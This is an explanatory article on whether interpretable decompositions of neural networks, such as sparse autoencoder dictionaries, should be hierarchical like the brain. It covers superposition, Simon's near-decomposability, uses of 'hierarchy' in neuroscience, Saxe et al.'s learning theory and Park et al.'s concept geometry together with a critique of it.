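# Hierarchical and flat organisation of learned knowledge in neural networks, and whether interpretable decompositions should mirror the brain

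## Background: taking a neural network apart, with the brain as a comparison

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples. The network's builders choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write down what the network learns, and people cannot simply read it from the finished weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to describe what a network has learned in a form people can understand. Its usual first step is to decompose the network, which means splitting its internal activity or its weights into parts that a person can study one by one.

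Researchers disagree about what parts a neural network should be divided into and how those parts should relate to each other. Many current methods return a flat list, in which nothing connects an entry for dogs to an entry for animals. Critics argue that knowledge is nested, with specific concepts under general ones, and that a good decomposition would be nested too. Some cite the human brain as the example to follow. To judge this argument, a reader needs a basic understanding of what is inside a network, how the flat methods produce their lists, and what neuroscientists mean by the parts of a brain.

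### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and puts out another. In the simplest kind of layer, each output number comes from one neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a simple rule to the total:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. "Activation" also refers to the vector of these numbers for a whole layer. The name "neuron" comes from biology, but a brain cell is far more complicated than this line of arithmetic.

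Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer reads from a running sum of this vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, then adds its own output to the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. Between them are multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons and process each token separately.

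The stream has some hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a model with 50 such layers, the stream holds results from a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions to keep them apart.

There is also no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model behaves exactly the same if the whole stream is rotated and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it is adjusted to match. The neurons of an MLP layer are different because ReLU acts on each one separately, which distinguishes those axes from other directions. That made neurons a natural place to look for readable units.

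### From neurons to directions

In 2015 and 2016, researchers went through language-processing networks by hand and found some readable neurons, which individually tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets or negation (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Many other neurons had no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make poor units of explanation because you learn little about the input from knowing that one is active, and a weight leading out of it has no single meaning.

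In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research, explains why that is such an obstacle by comparing a network to a compiled program. The network's activations correspond to the program's memory. A statement like y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, so anyone reverse-engineering the program must first work out which parts of memory hold which variables. Olah argues that we must do the same for activations. In his view, finding the variables is necessary for understanding a network. Modularity, meaning a division of the network into larger working units, only makes understanding easier.

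If the variables are not neurons, they may be directions. Each activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons. Word vectors gave an early hint. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and you land near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Generalised, the idea is that a network represents properties of its input as directions, and that an activation is a sum of them:

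x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction for the first property and f₁ is how strongly that property is present. Such a property is a feature.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". Counting any function of the input would make "cat or car" as good a feature as "cat", while counting only properties that people can understand would exclude anything a network had learned that people had not discovered. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead defines a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. This definition doesn't settle how specific features should be, since a larger network might have a neuron for dogs, for terriers, or for both.

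### Three features in two dimensions

In a layer of 512 neurons, at most 512 directions can all be perpendicular to each other. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest version with more than two directions in a plane. Three arrows of length one, each representing a feature, start at the centre of a clock face, with A pointing to 12, B to 4 and C to 8. The plane has two dimensions, so the layer has two neurons, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical. The layer stores a set of features as the point reached by adding their arrows. Each feature's readout is how far that point lies along the feature's arrow, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. Any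 two arrows are 120° apart, so each one registers as −½ along the others before ReLU is applied.

| Features present | Where the sum lands | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 o'clock | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 2 o'clock | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | the centre | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | the centre | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single feature perfectly, but it recovers two at once at only half strength. All three at once cancel, so no method of reading could distinguish them from an empty input. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand. Although the features are distinct, each neuron responds to more than one of them,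 the vertical neuron to all three and the horizontal one to B and C.

Networks can learn such arrangements by themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

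Real layers have far more room. Shi and colleagues show that for n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. For three arrows in a plane the minimum is 1.5, which the clock face meets exactly. For 4,096 features in a layer of 512 neurons, the same formula allows a typical overlap as low as about 0.04, compared with ½ on the clock face. Packing in eight features per neuron can therefore cause fairly little interference, as long as few of them are active together.

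Superposition would make neurons hard to read, but researchers dispute whether it is the main reason they are. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular features by 45° also makes every neuron polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the learned features meant to replace them.

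### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store features as overlapping directions, recovering them means working back from the sum to its ingredients. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on activations collected from the first. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, and b and c are vectors of constants. The vector f is usually much longer than x, and each number in it is one latent. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and x̂ is the sum of those directions, each in proportion to its latent, plus the constant c. Together the latents and their directions form a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

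loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error, which is small when x̂ is close to x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is small when the latents are mostly zero, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. Without the penalty, an SAE with plenty of latents could reconstruct x in endless ways, nearly all of them uninformative. The penalty favours solutions in which a few latents account for each activation. The columns of W_dec must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

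Bricken and colleagues used this method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They collected eight billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, then studied one with 4,096 in detail. They deliberately kept the encoder (the first of the two formulas) simple, because existing stronger methods for the same mathematical problem might find structure that the network's own layers, which are about as simple as an SAE, could not use.

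A latent is not necessarily a feature. An SAE's designers choose how many latents it has, and rebuilding an activation well does not prove that the network itself uses the same components. Other researchers have since fitted 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Shi and colleagues report that roughly 12 million of these are ever active, but that figure is not a count of what Claude knows.

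The loss has no term for relations between latents, such as one being a special case of another. Latents do influence each other during training, because they reconstruct x together, but reordering them, along with their weights, does not change the loss. A latent for dogs and a latent for animals may both appear, but a researcher has to look for the link between them afterwards, for instance by checking whether one fires whenever the other does. The tests that Bricken and colleagues set for a good decomposition don't require stated relations between features either. They require that people can understand when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and that the features account for a good share of what the layer does.

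When concepts are nested, as dictionaries grow, general latents can split into specific ones (feature splitting) or fail to activate on cases that a specific latent covers (feature absorption).

Other methods split the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model with 67 million parameters.

### The brain as a comparison

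Barez and colleagues trace the SAE to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual part of the brain respond to natural scenes. So appealing to the brain is not in itself an argument against a flat dictionary. People who want hierarchy usually have in mind structures larger than single cells.

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick, and in humans it contains roughly 16 billion nerve cells. Neuroscientists divide it into areas that differ in how their cells are laid out, what they connect to and what they respond to. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, is the first cortical area that most signals from the eyes reach. Brain scans also show large-scale brain networks, which are groups of areas, often far apart, whose activity rises and falls together. One of these networks supports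 language, and another, the default network, is most active when people let their minds wander. A single point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of cells or more, so the scans show little of what individual cells do. Recordings from individual cells can be hard to interpret too. In the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, many cells respond to combinations of the things an animal must keep track of in a task, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. This resembles polysemanticity, though Shi and colleagues warn against treating every neuron with several responses as the same phenomenon.

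Brain areas and networks are groups of cells, whereas an SAE's latents are directions that can involve every neuron in a layer. Copying the brain could therefore mean several different things, and the case for doing so depends on three separate questions. Is the knowledge in trained networks hierarchical? If it is, should a decomposition show the hierarchy, or is a flat list enough, with the relations worked out later? Is the brain the right model for what the parts should be and how they should fit together?

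## What is meant by hierarchical and by flat

Suppose a network receives a photograph of a terrier and returns the label "dog". People could call this network hierarchical for at least four reasons, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A taxonomic hierarchy orders concepts by generality. A terrier is a kind of dog, a dog is a kind of mammal, and a mammal is a kind of animal, so anything true of all mammals is true of all dogs. If the network has a feature for each concept, the mammal feature should be present whenever the dog feature is.

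A part-whole hierarchy orders things by composition. The dog in the photograph has a head, the head has ears, and the image of an ear consists of edges and patches of fur. Parts don't inherit properties from the whole in the same way, so the fact that a dog can bark doesn't mean its ear can. The two kinds of hierarchy are easy to confuse because both produce branching diagrams. WordNet, a hand-built database of English words, stores the two kinds of relation separately. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a guide for programmers, lists "canine" among the things a dog is a kind of, and "pack" among the things a dog is a member of.

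A processing hierarchy orders stages of computation. An image classifier may detect edges first, then ears and muzzles, then dogs. These stages follow the part-whole order, but a network could also detect the animal's outline before any of its parts. Every network with more than one layer has a processing hierarchy, so the term adds little without a claim about what each stage computes.

Nested modules are groups of densely connected units that contain smaller groups of the same kind. The classifier might have a group of units for animals that contains one group for dogs and another for birds. This definition does not specify how dense the connections must be.

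### Nested modules and levels of description

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gives a precise answer in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A table records how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small threshold, ε. Simon calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable.

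To see what follows, take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Let heat flow at a rate of 1 per hour within a room and 0.01 per hour between any two cubicles in different rooms. The temperature of the first cubicle then changes at the rate

dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁) + 0.01(B₂ − A₁)

and the other three follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for A₂ shows that the gap between the two cubicles in room A shrinks in proportion to e^(−2.02t), so it halves about every 21 minutes. The gap between the average temperatures of the two rooms shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.04t) and takes about 17 hours to halve.

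This illustrates Simon's two general propositions. In the short run, each module behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other modules affect it only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature.

So far the building has modules, but they are not nested. They would be nested if the rooms were on several floors, with much thicker insulation between floors than between rooms. The table would then have blocks within blocks and need a second, smaller ε. A system can easily have modules with no larger grouping above them.

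Applying this to a neural network requires two more decisions. Neurons in the same layer have no direct connections to each other, so researchers must group them by their connections to other layers, or by how much changing one unit alters the effect of another. They must also choose what counts as a unit. For example, a layer that doubles one number and leaves another unchanged has a table of weights with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it splits perfectly into two parts. If the axes of its input and output are rotated by 45°, the same operation has 1.5 on the diagonal and entries of size 0.5 elsewhere. A network could therefore be modular in terms of directions but not in terms of neurons, or the reverse.

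Near-decomposability also explains when a coarser description works. Once the cubicles within each room have reached similar temperatures, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperature of the whole building will change. Removing the other thermometers simplifies the description without changing the building. Similarly, someone could describe the dog classifier as a device that labels photographs, a set of detectors for ears and fur, or several million multiplications. Having several levels of description doesn't show that the classifier itself has levels, but whether a coarse description predicts anything does depend on the classifier.

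Simon left open how far we understand the world because it is hierarchical, and how far it only looks hierarchical because we fail to notice or understand the parts that are not. He also pointed out that outlines leave out relations between small parts of different large parts. For example, an outline of the terrier that lists ears under "head" and a tail under "body" has no place to record that the ears and the tail are the same colour.

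### How neuroscientists use the word

Neuroscience is no tidier. When Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, searched a medical database for "hierarchy", "brain" and "network", they found more than 2,500 references, and the meaning sometimes changed within a single paper. They distinguished at least four uses:

| Use | What determines an area's position | Closest sense for artificial networks |
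|---|---|---|
| Projection sequence | the fewest connections between it and the sense organs | processing hierarchy |
| Gradient of features | a property that changes gradually across the cortex, such as the density of cells | none |
| Progression of scales | which larger units contain it, and which smaller ones it contains | nested modules |
| Sorting by layer patterns | the cortical layers in which its connections begin and end | none |

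Cortical layers are sheets of cells stacked within each area, not successive stages like the layers of an artificial network. The difference matters because the best-known diagram of the visual cortex sorts areas by layer pattern, but many viewers think it shows how many steps each area is from the eye. Hilgetag and Goulas don't consider their list complete, and mention a possible fifth use, in which higher areas control lower ones as a manager controls subordinates.

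Burnston and Haueis (2020), in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, group the various meanings of hierarchy under two approaches. In a representational hierarchy, areas form a sequence, and each computes something more abstract from the output of the areas below it. In a topological hierarchy, an area ranks higher the more central it is to the brain's wiring, regardless of what it represents. An area may be central because it has many connections, for instance, or because many of the shortest routes between other areas pass through it. An area's rank can differ sharply between the two. The visual area V4, for example, is midway up the usual representational hierarchy but close to the top of the topological one.

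Burnston and Haueis group gradients and layer patterns with the representational approach, and projection sequences and nested modules with the topological one. This grouping is rough because an area's distance from the eyes and its centrality are different quantities. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) describe three ways to relate the two approaches. The topological findings could add detail to the representational picture, they could contradict and replace it, or the two approaches could describe different aspects of the brain that serve different research goals.

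None of these uses is taxonomic. The representational hierarchy comes closest because it runs from the concrete to the abstract, but abstraction is not the same as generality. An area that responds to faces is more abstract than one that responds to edges, but an edge is not a kind of face. Citing the brain's hierarchy as a reason to file "dog" under "mammal" in a dictionary of latents therefore uses "hierarchy" in two different senses.

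### Two meanings of flat

Calling a list flat can mean that its items are unrelated, or that the list leaves out their relations. The settings of ten separate light switches are flat in the first way, because knowing the position of one doesn't help you predict the others. A telephone directory is flat in the second way. It may list a grandmother, her son and her granddaughter without showing how they are related.

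The dictionary of a standard SAE is flat whatever the network has learned, so a flat dictionary is not evidence that the network's knowledge is flat. Nested knowledge is not sufficient reason to reject the dictionary either, because a researcher may be able to reconstruct the relations afterwards. Feature absorption can make this harder, for example by stopping a latent for animals from firing on dogs.

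Simon uses "flat" in another way, for a system that divides directly into a very large number of parts. By his definition a diamond is a hierarchy, since it consists of atoms that consist of smaller particles, but it is a very flat one because there is no level between the crystal and its many atoms. Flatness in this sense is a matter of degree. A dictionary that sorts a million latents under ten headings is hierarchical but still very flat, and its hierarchy would not help a reader much.

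### Content and mechanism

A network has hierarchical content if the knowledge it has learned forms a tree, as in taxonomic and part-whole hierarchies. It has a hierarchical mechanism if its computation is organised in levels, as in processing hierarchies and nested modules. A network can have either one without the other.

Content can be hierarchical even when the mechanism that produces it is not. For example, a table could list every possible photograph of a terrier beside the words "terrier, dog, mammal, animal". These categories are nested, but the mechanism only looks up a row. A real case is word2vec, which gives each word a single vector based on which words tend to appear near it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observed that words close together in WordNet's taxonomy appear near each other more often.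 They proved that, in an idealised tree, this pattern is enough to make the vectors separate broad categories first and finer ones later.

Four words show why. Give each of "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" a similarity of 1 to itself, a to the other word in its category (animal or plant) and b to the two words outside it. The vectors' variation along the direction that separates animals from plants is

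1 + a − 2b

and along the direction that separates birds from fish it is

1 − a

The broad split is the larger one whenever a is greater than b, that is, when words in the same category appear together more often than words in different categories. The calculation does not refer to stages, modules or a tree. Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to predict the next token. They conclude that tree-like geometry in a language model need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

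Arithmetic with months is the opposite case. No month is a kind of any other, so months form no taxonomy. Yet Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" in stages. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 at around layer 18, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

Their evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When the researchers copied part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from months into sums, the model gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The model also uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

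This case also shows that the arrangement of concepts can reveal little about the computation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use those circles to do this kind of arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues found a circle at the word for the starting month or day. But where Llama-3.1-8B combines its two inputs, they could not find a circle for the answer, which they could reliably detect only from layer 22 onwards. The model computes the sum using a base-10 code unrelated to the number 12.

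Arguments for hierarchical decomposition often start with nested concepts and conclude that the network's machinery is nested too. That conclusion needs separate support, because either can be nested without the other. A dictionary that lists dogs under mammals might describe a network's content very well without explaining how the network recognises a dog.

### Concepts that do not fit a tree

Even content with a clear order may not form a tree. In a tree, every item except the one at the top has exactly one parent. Many dogs are both mammals and pets, and neither category contains the other, since whales are not pets and goldfish are not mammals. According to NLTK, "dog" also has two parents in WordNet, "canine" and "domestic animal".

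A directed acyclic graph (DAG) allows this. Its links all run one way, here from the specific to the general, and no path along them leads back to its starting point. An item can have any number of parents. The number of steps from "dog" to the top then depends on the route, so "dog" no longer has a single level.

Turning such a graph into a tree requires either cutting links or duplicating items. Nava and Wyart cut links to obtain the trees for their tests, keeping for each word only the parent that put it deepest in the taxonomy. By that rule, "dog" stays under "canine" and loses its link to "domestic animal". Their results therefore don't show how the vectors represent categories that cut across each other. A decomposition that allows each latent only one parent must likewise either leave dogs out of "pet" or have separate latents for pets that are mammals, pets that are fish, and so on.

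Days of the week are harder still to represent, because they form a cycle. A tree with all seven under "day" is correct but omits their order. A line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days six steps apart, although they are neighbours. A DAG can't represent the cycle either, because the links from each day to the next lead back to the start.

The natural shape for the days of the week is a ring, though perhaps not a continuous one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between two neighbouring days represent anything in Llama-3.1-8B, such as a time of day. They moved the activation for a day up to halfway towards the next or previous day, then had the model predict the hour of an event such as a train's departure. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction associated with early or late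 times changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters once the researchers removed the shifts that affected all seven days equally.

On this evidence, the model's weekdays are closer to seven separate items with a fixed order than to a continuous dial. A flat list could describe them well if it also recorded which days are adjacent, and a taxonomy would add nothing. This may not hold for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues left for future work.

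## Whether networks learn knowledge that is hierarchical

Weekdays have no taxonomy to learn, but living things do, and they are the usual test case. The clearest theory of how a network could learn such a taxonomy concerns a network so simple that its whole course of training has an exact solution. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, study a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output the item's properties. It has two layers of weights and no ReLU:

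ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x identifies the item and ŷ lists the predicted properties. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error. Without ReLU, the two matrices can compute only what a single matrix could, but training changes them differently than it would a single matrix.

### Broad distinctions first

Take four items and seven properties. (Saxe and colleagues use the same items with five properties. Adding "grows" and "has roots" makes the arithmetic tidier.)

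| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits this table into independent patterns. Each pattern assigns a number to every item and links those numbers to the properties that go with them. A pattern's singular value, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for.

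For the contrast between animals and plants, the canary and the salmon each have a weight of ½, and the oak and the rose each have a weight of −½. Each property's total is the sum of the weights of the items that have it. The total is 1 for "moves", −1 for "has roots", 0 for "grows", and ½ or −½ for each of the four properties that belong to a single item. The squares of these totals add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 4 × ¼ = 3, so s = √3. The same calculation gives √7 for what all four items share and 1 for each contrast within a pair.

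Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. If the weights start out small and random, Saxe and colleagues show that a grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor a appears because a signal has to pass through both matrices. Correcting one of them achieves little until the other carries the pattern too, so learning starts slowly and then snowballs, and it snowballs faster when s is larger. Starting from a small strength ε, the network needs a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to learn a pattern. A network with a single matrix has no such feedback, and its time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

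| Pattern | s | Two matrices | One matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four items share | √7 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| animals against plants | √3 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The network with two matrices therefore learns what living things have in common, then tells animals from plants, and only then tells the individuals apart. Between these stages it makes a specific kind of mistake. Its score for "flies" develops as follows, if each stage finishes before the next begins:

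| Patterns learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| also animals against plants | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| also the contrasts within pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle stage, the network predicts that the salmon is as likely to fly as the canary, although no training example contained a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues found that this kind of error also rises and then falls in their version of the example. They compare it to young children's belief that worms have bones, which is also hard to explain by direct experience. They prove that a network with a single weight matrix never goes through such a phase.

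Nonlinear networks can learn in this order too. In an earlier simulation, which Saxe and colleagues reproduce, one first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The proof covers only linear networks that start with small weights. It also assumes that the inputs, unlike photographs, are nearly uncorrelated, so the canary's input is no more like the salmon's than like the oak's.

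The network here has learned hierarchical content. "First" refers to the order of training. After training, the network produces everything it has learned about a canary in the same two matrix multiplications, without computing that a canary is an animal before computing that it can fly. Multiplying the two matrices together gives a single matrix that produces identical answers.

The hidden layer has no nested parts either. The theory fixes the hidden activations only up to an arbitrary rotation, so the network need not have a neuron for animals or a group of neurons for each branch of the tree. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks on the same data from different small random weights, the individual neurons responded to different mixtures of items, but the similarities between items were nearly identical. A researcher could therefore find a real contrast between animals and plants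 in such a network, but looking for a module that handles animals would be a waste of time.

### When the data are not a tree

The tree in this example comes from the data. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with its partner and one with each item in the other pair. The broad contrast is the stronger one because items share more within pairs than across them, as in the word vectors that Nava and Wyart analysed.

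In a larger tree of categories, a network need not learn the broadest distinction first. For example, if birds had less in common with fish than with plants, the network would separate birds from fish before it separated animals from plants. Saxe and colleagues suggest that data of roughly this kind could explain why people are quickest to name things at a middle level, as a "bird" rather than an "animal" or a "robin".

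Their equations apply equally well to data with no hierarchy. When they arranged items in a ring, so that neighbours shared the most properties, the network learned waves around the ring, longest first. Properties such as "male" and "female", which cut across a taxonomy, produced patterns that cut across it too.

Separate categories with no larger grouping are another case, and Saxe and colleagues worked out how small such a category can be before the network misses it. Suppose a category contains K items that tend to share L properties, among N items and M properties in total. An item in the category has each of those properties with probability p, and every other combination of item and property occurs with a lower probability q. The network learns the category only if its coherence, C, is greater than 1:

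C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KL / √(NM)

If there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and the term in square brackets equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low for the network to distinguish it from noise.

The theory predicts that networks learn the strongest regularities in their data first, so it predicts a tree-like result only when the data are tree-like. There is good evidence that the data are tree-like in the case of word vectors. The broad-to-fine pattern that Nava and Wyart found in word2vec and Gemma 2B held across many parts of WordNet. For each of many starting concepts, they sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 words each. The vectors matched the predicted order much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words.

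That experiment tests only the finished vectors, so it can't confirm the order of learning that Saxe and colleagues derived. Its set of concepts also excludes words with several meanings, which a language model has to interpret from context. The mathematical theory applies to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart describe extending it to transformer training as an open challenge.

### A vector for "animal"

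In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derive how a language model's vectors for "animal" and "mammal" should be related if the model represents both. They base the derivation on the last step of the model's computation.

To predict the next token, the model uses a vector λ for the text so far and a fixed vector γ, called the unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The probability that a token comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ), where λ·γ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Adding a vector v to λ therefore multiplies the odds between any two tokens by a factor that depends on v and their unembeddings but not on the text.

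Park and colleagues treat a concept as the set of tokens that fall under it. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to λ makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities within any concept that is subordinate to "animal" or can vary independently of it. For example, adding the vector must not make mammal words more likely relative to bird words, or French words more likely relative to English ones.

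This definition requires all animal words to have the same dot product with the animal vector, since otherwise adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". With a suitable choice of origin, all other words must have a dot product of zero with it. The shared value also gives the vector a natural length. Subtracting one concept from another only makes sense if concepts have lengths as well as directions.

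A two-dimensional example shows what follows. Put the mammal words at (1, 1), the bird words at (1, −1) and the plant words at (0, 0). The animal vector is then (1, 0), because adding it raises the score of every animal word by 1 and leaves the plants alone. The mammal vector is (1, 1). The difference between the two is (0, 1), which raises mammals, lowers birds and is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a specific concept and a more general one above it:

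ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it. The theorem assumes vectors that meet the definition exactly, which Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce. It describes what clean control over a concept would require, and experiments have to test whether a trained model comes close.

Park and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 2B, and report largely similar results for LLaMA-3-8B. The theory requires coordinates in which concepts that vary independently are perpendicular. They approximated these coordinates by whitening the unembeddings, which means shifting and stretching the space until the token vectors are centred on zero and spread equally in all directions. They then estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's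 vocabulary.

A vector estimated from 70% of a concept's words had roughly the predicted dot product with the remaining 30% and a dot product near zero with random words. The predicted right angles between general concepts and the vector differences below them in the hierarchy also appeared, at least approximately.

They also tested the effect of adding a vector that points from "plant" towards "animal". It raised the odds of an animal word against a plant word by a factor of about 170 (geometric mean). The odds of a mammal word against a reptile word hardly changed on average. For individual pairs of words, though, one standard deviation was a factor of more than three in either direction, so the vector still favoured particular animals over others.

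Park and colleagues acknowledge a large limit of their theory, which depends on how the final vector produces probabilities and does not address earlier layers. Whitening the unembeddings doesn't supply the right coordinates for those layers either. The results therefore can't show whether a model uses the taxonomy while computing that final vector. The method also needs concepts that correspond to lists of single tokens, and it is hard to see which tokens would define truthfulness.

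Park and colleagues still argue that because meaning is hierarchical, interpretability methods should respect that hierarchy. Vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, which could make them hard for a sparse autoencoder to separate. A dictionary would avoid this overlap if it had one entry for "animal" and others for what distinguishes mammals and birds from animals in general. How much the geometry supports their argument depends on whether it reflects the model or the way they measured it.

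### Bleggs and rubes

Critics suspected that the right angles came from the method of measurement, so they ran the same code on nonsense categories made up of about a hundred unrelated things each, and again on an untrained unembedding matrix. The right angles appeared in both cases.

Made-up categories show how this can happen. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other after whitening. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and call d, e and f "rubes". Call a on its own a "lant", so that a lant is a kind of blegg. In this simple case, the vector for a category is the average of its tokens' vectors:

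ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3

ℓ(lant) = a

The dot product of blegg with lant is ⅓, and the dot product of blegg with itself is also ⅓ (3 × 1/9). So blegg is exactly perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg, as the theorem implies, even though the categories are meaningless and no model has learned them.

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). The critics concluded that the result is trivial in high dimensions.

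High dimensions are only part of the explanation, however. Suppose someone wrongly files d, which is a rube, under blegg. The cosine between blegg and the difference d − blegg is −½, far from the 0 of a right angle, because subtracting blegg from something unrelated leaves a vector that points partly away from blegg. Park and colleagues ran a similar control by pairing concepts with randomly chosen parents, and the cosines were also far from zero, so not everything in the test is perpendicular to everything else. This is weak evidence about meaning, since blegg and d give the same result. The lant passes the test because its token counts towards both averages.

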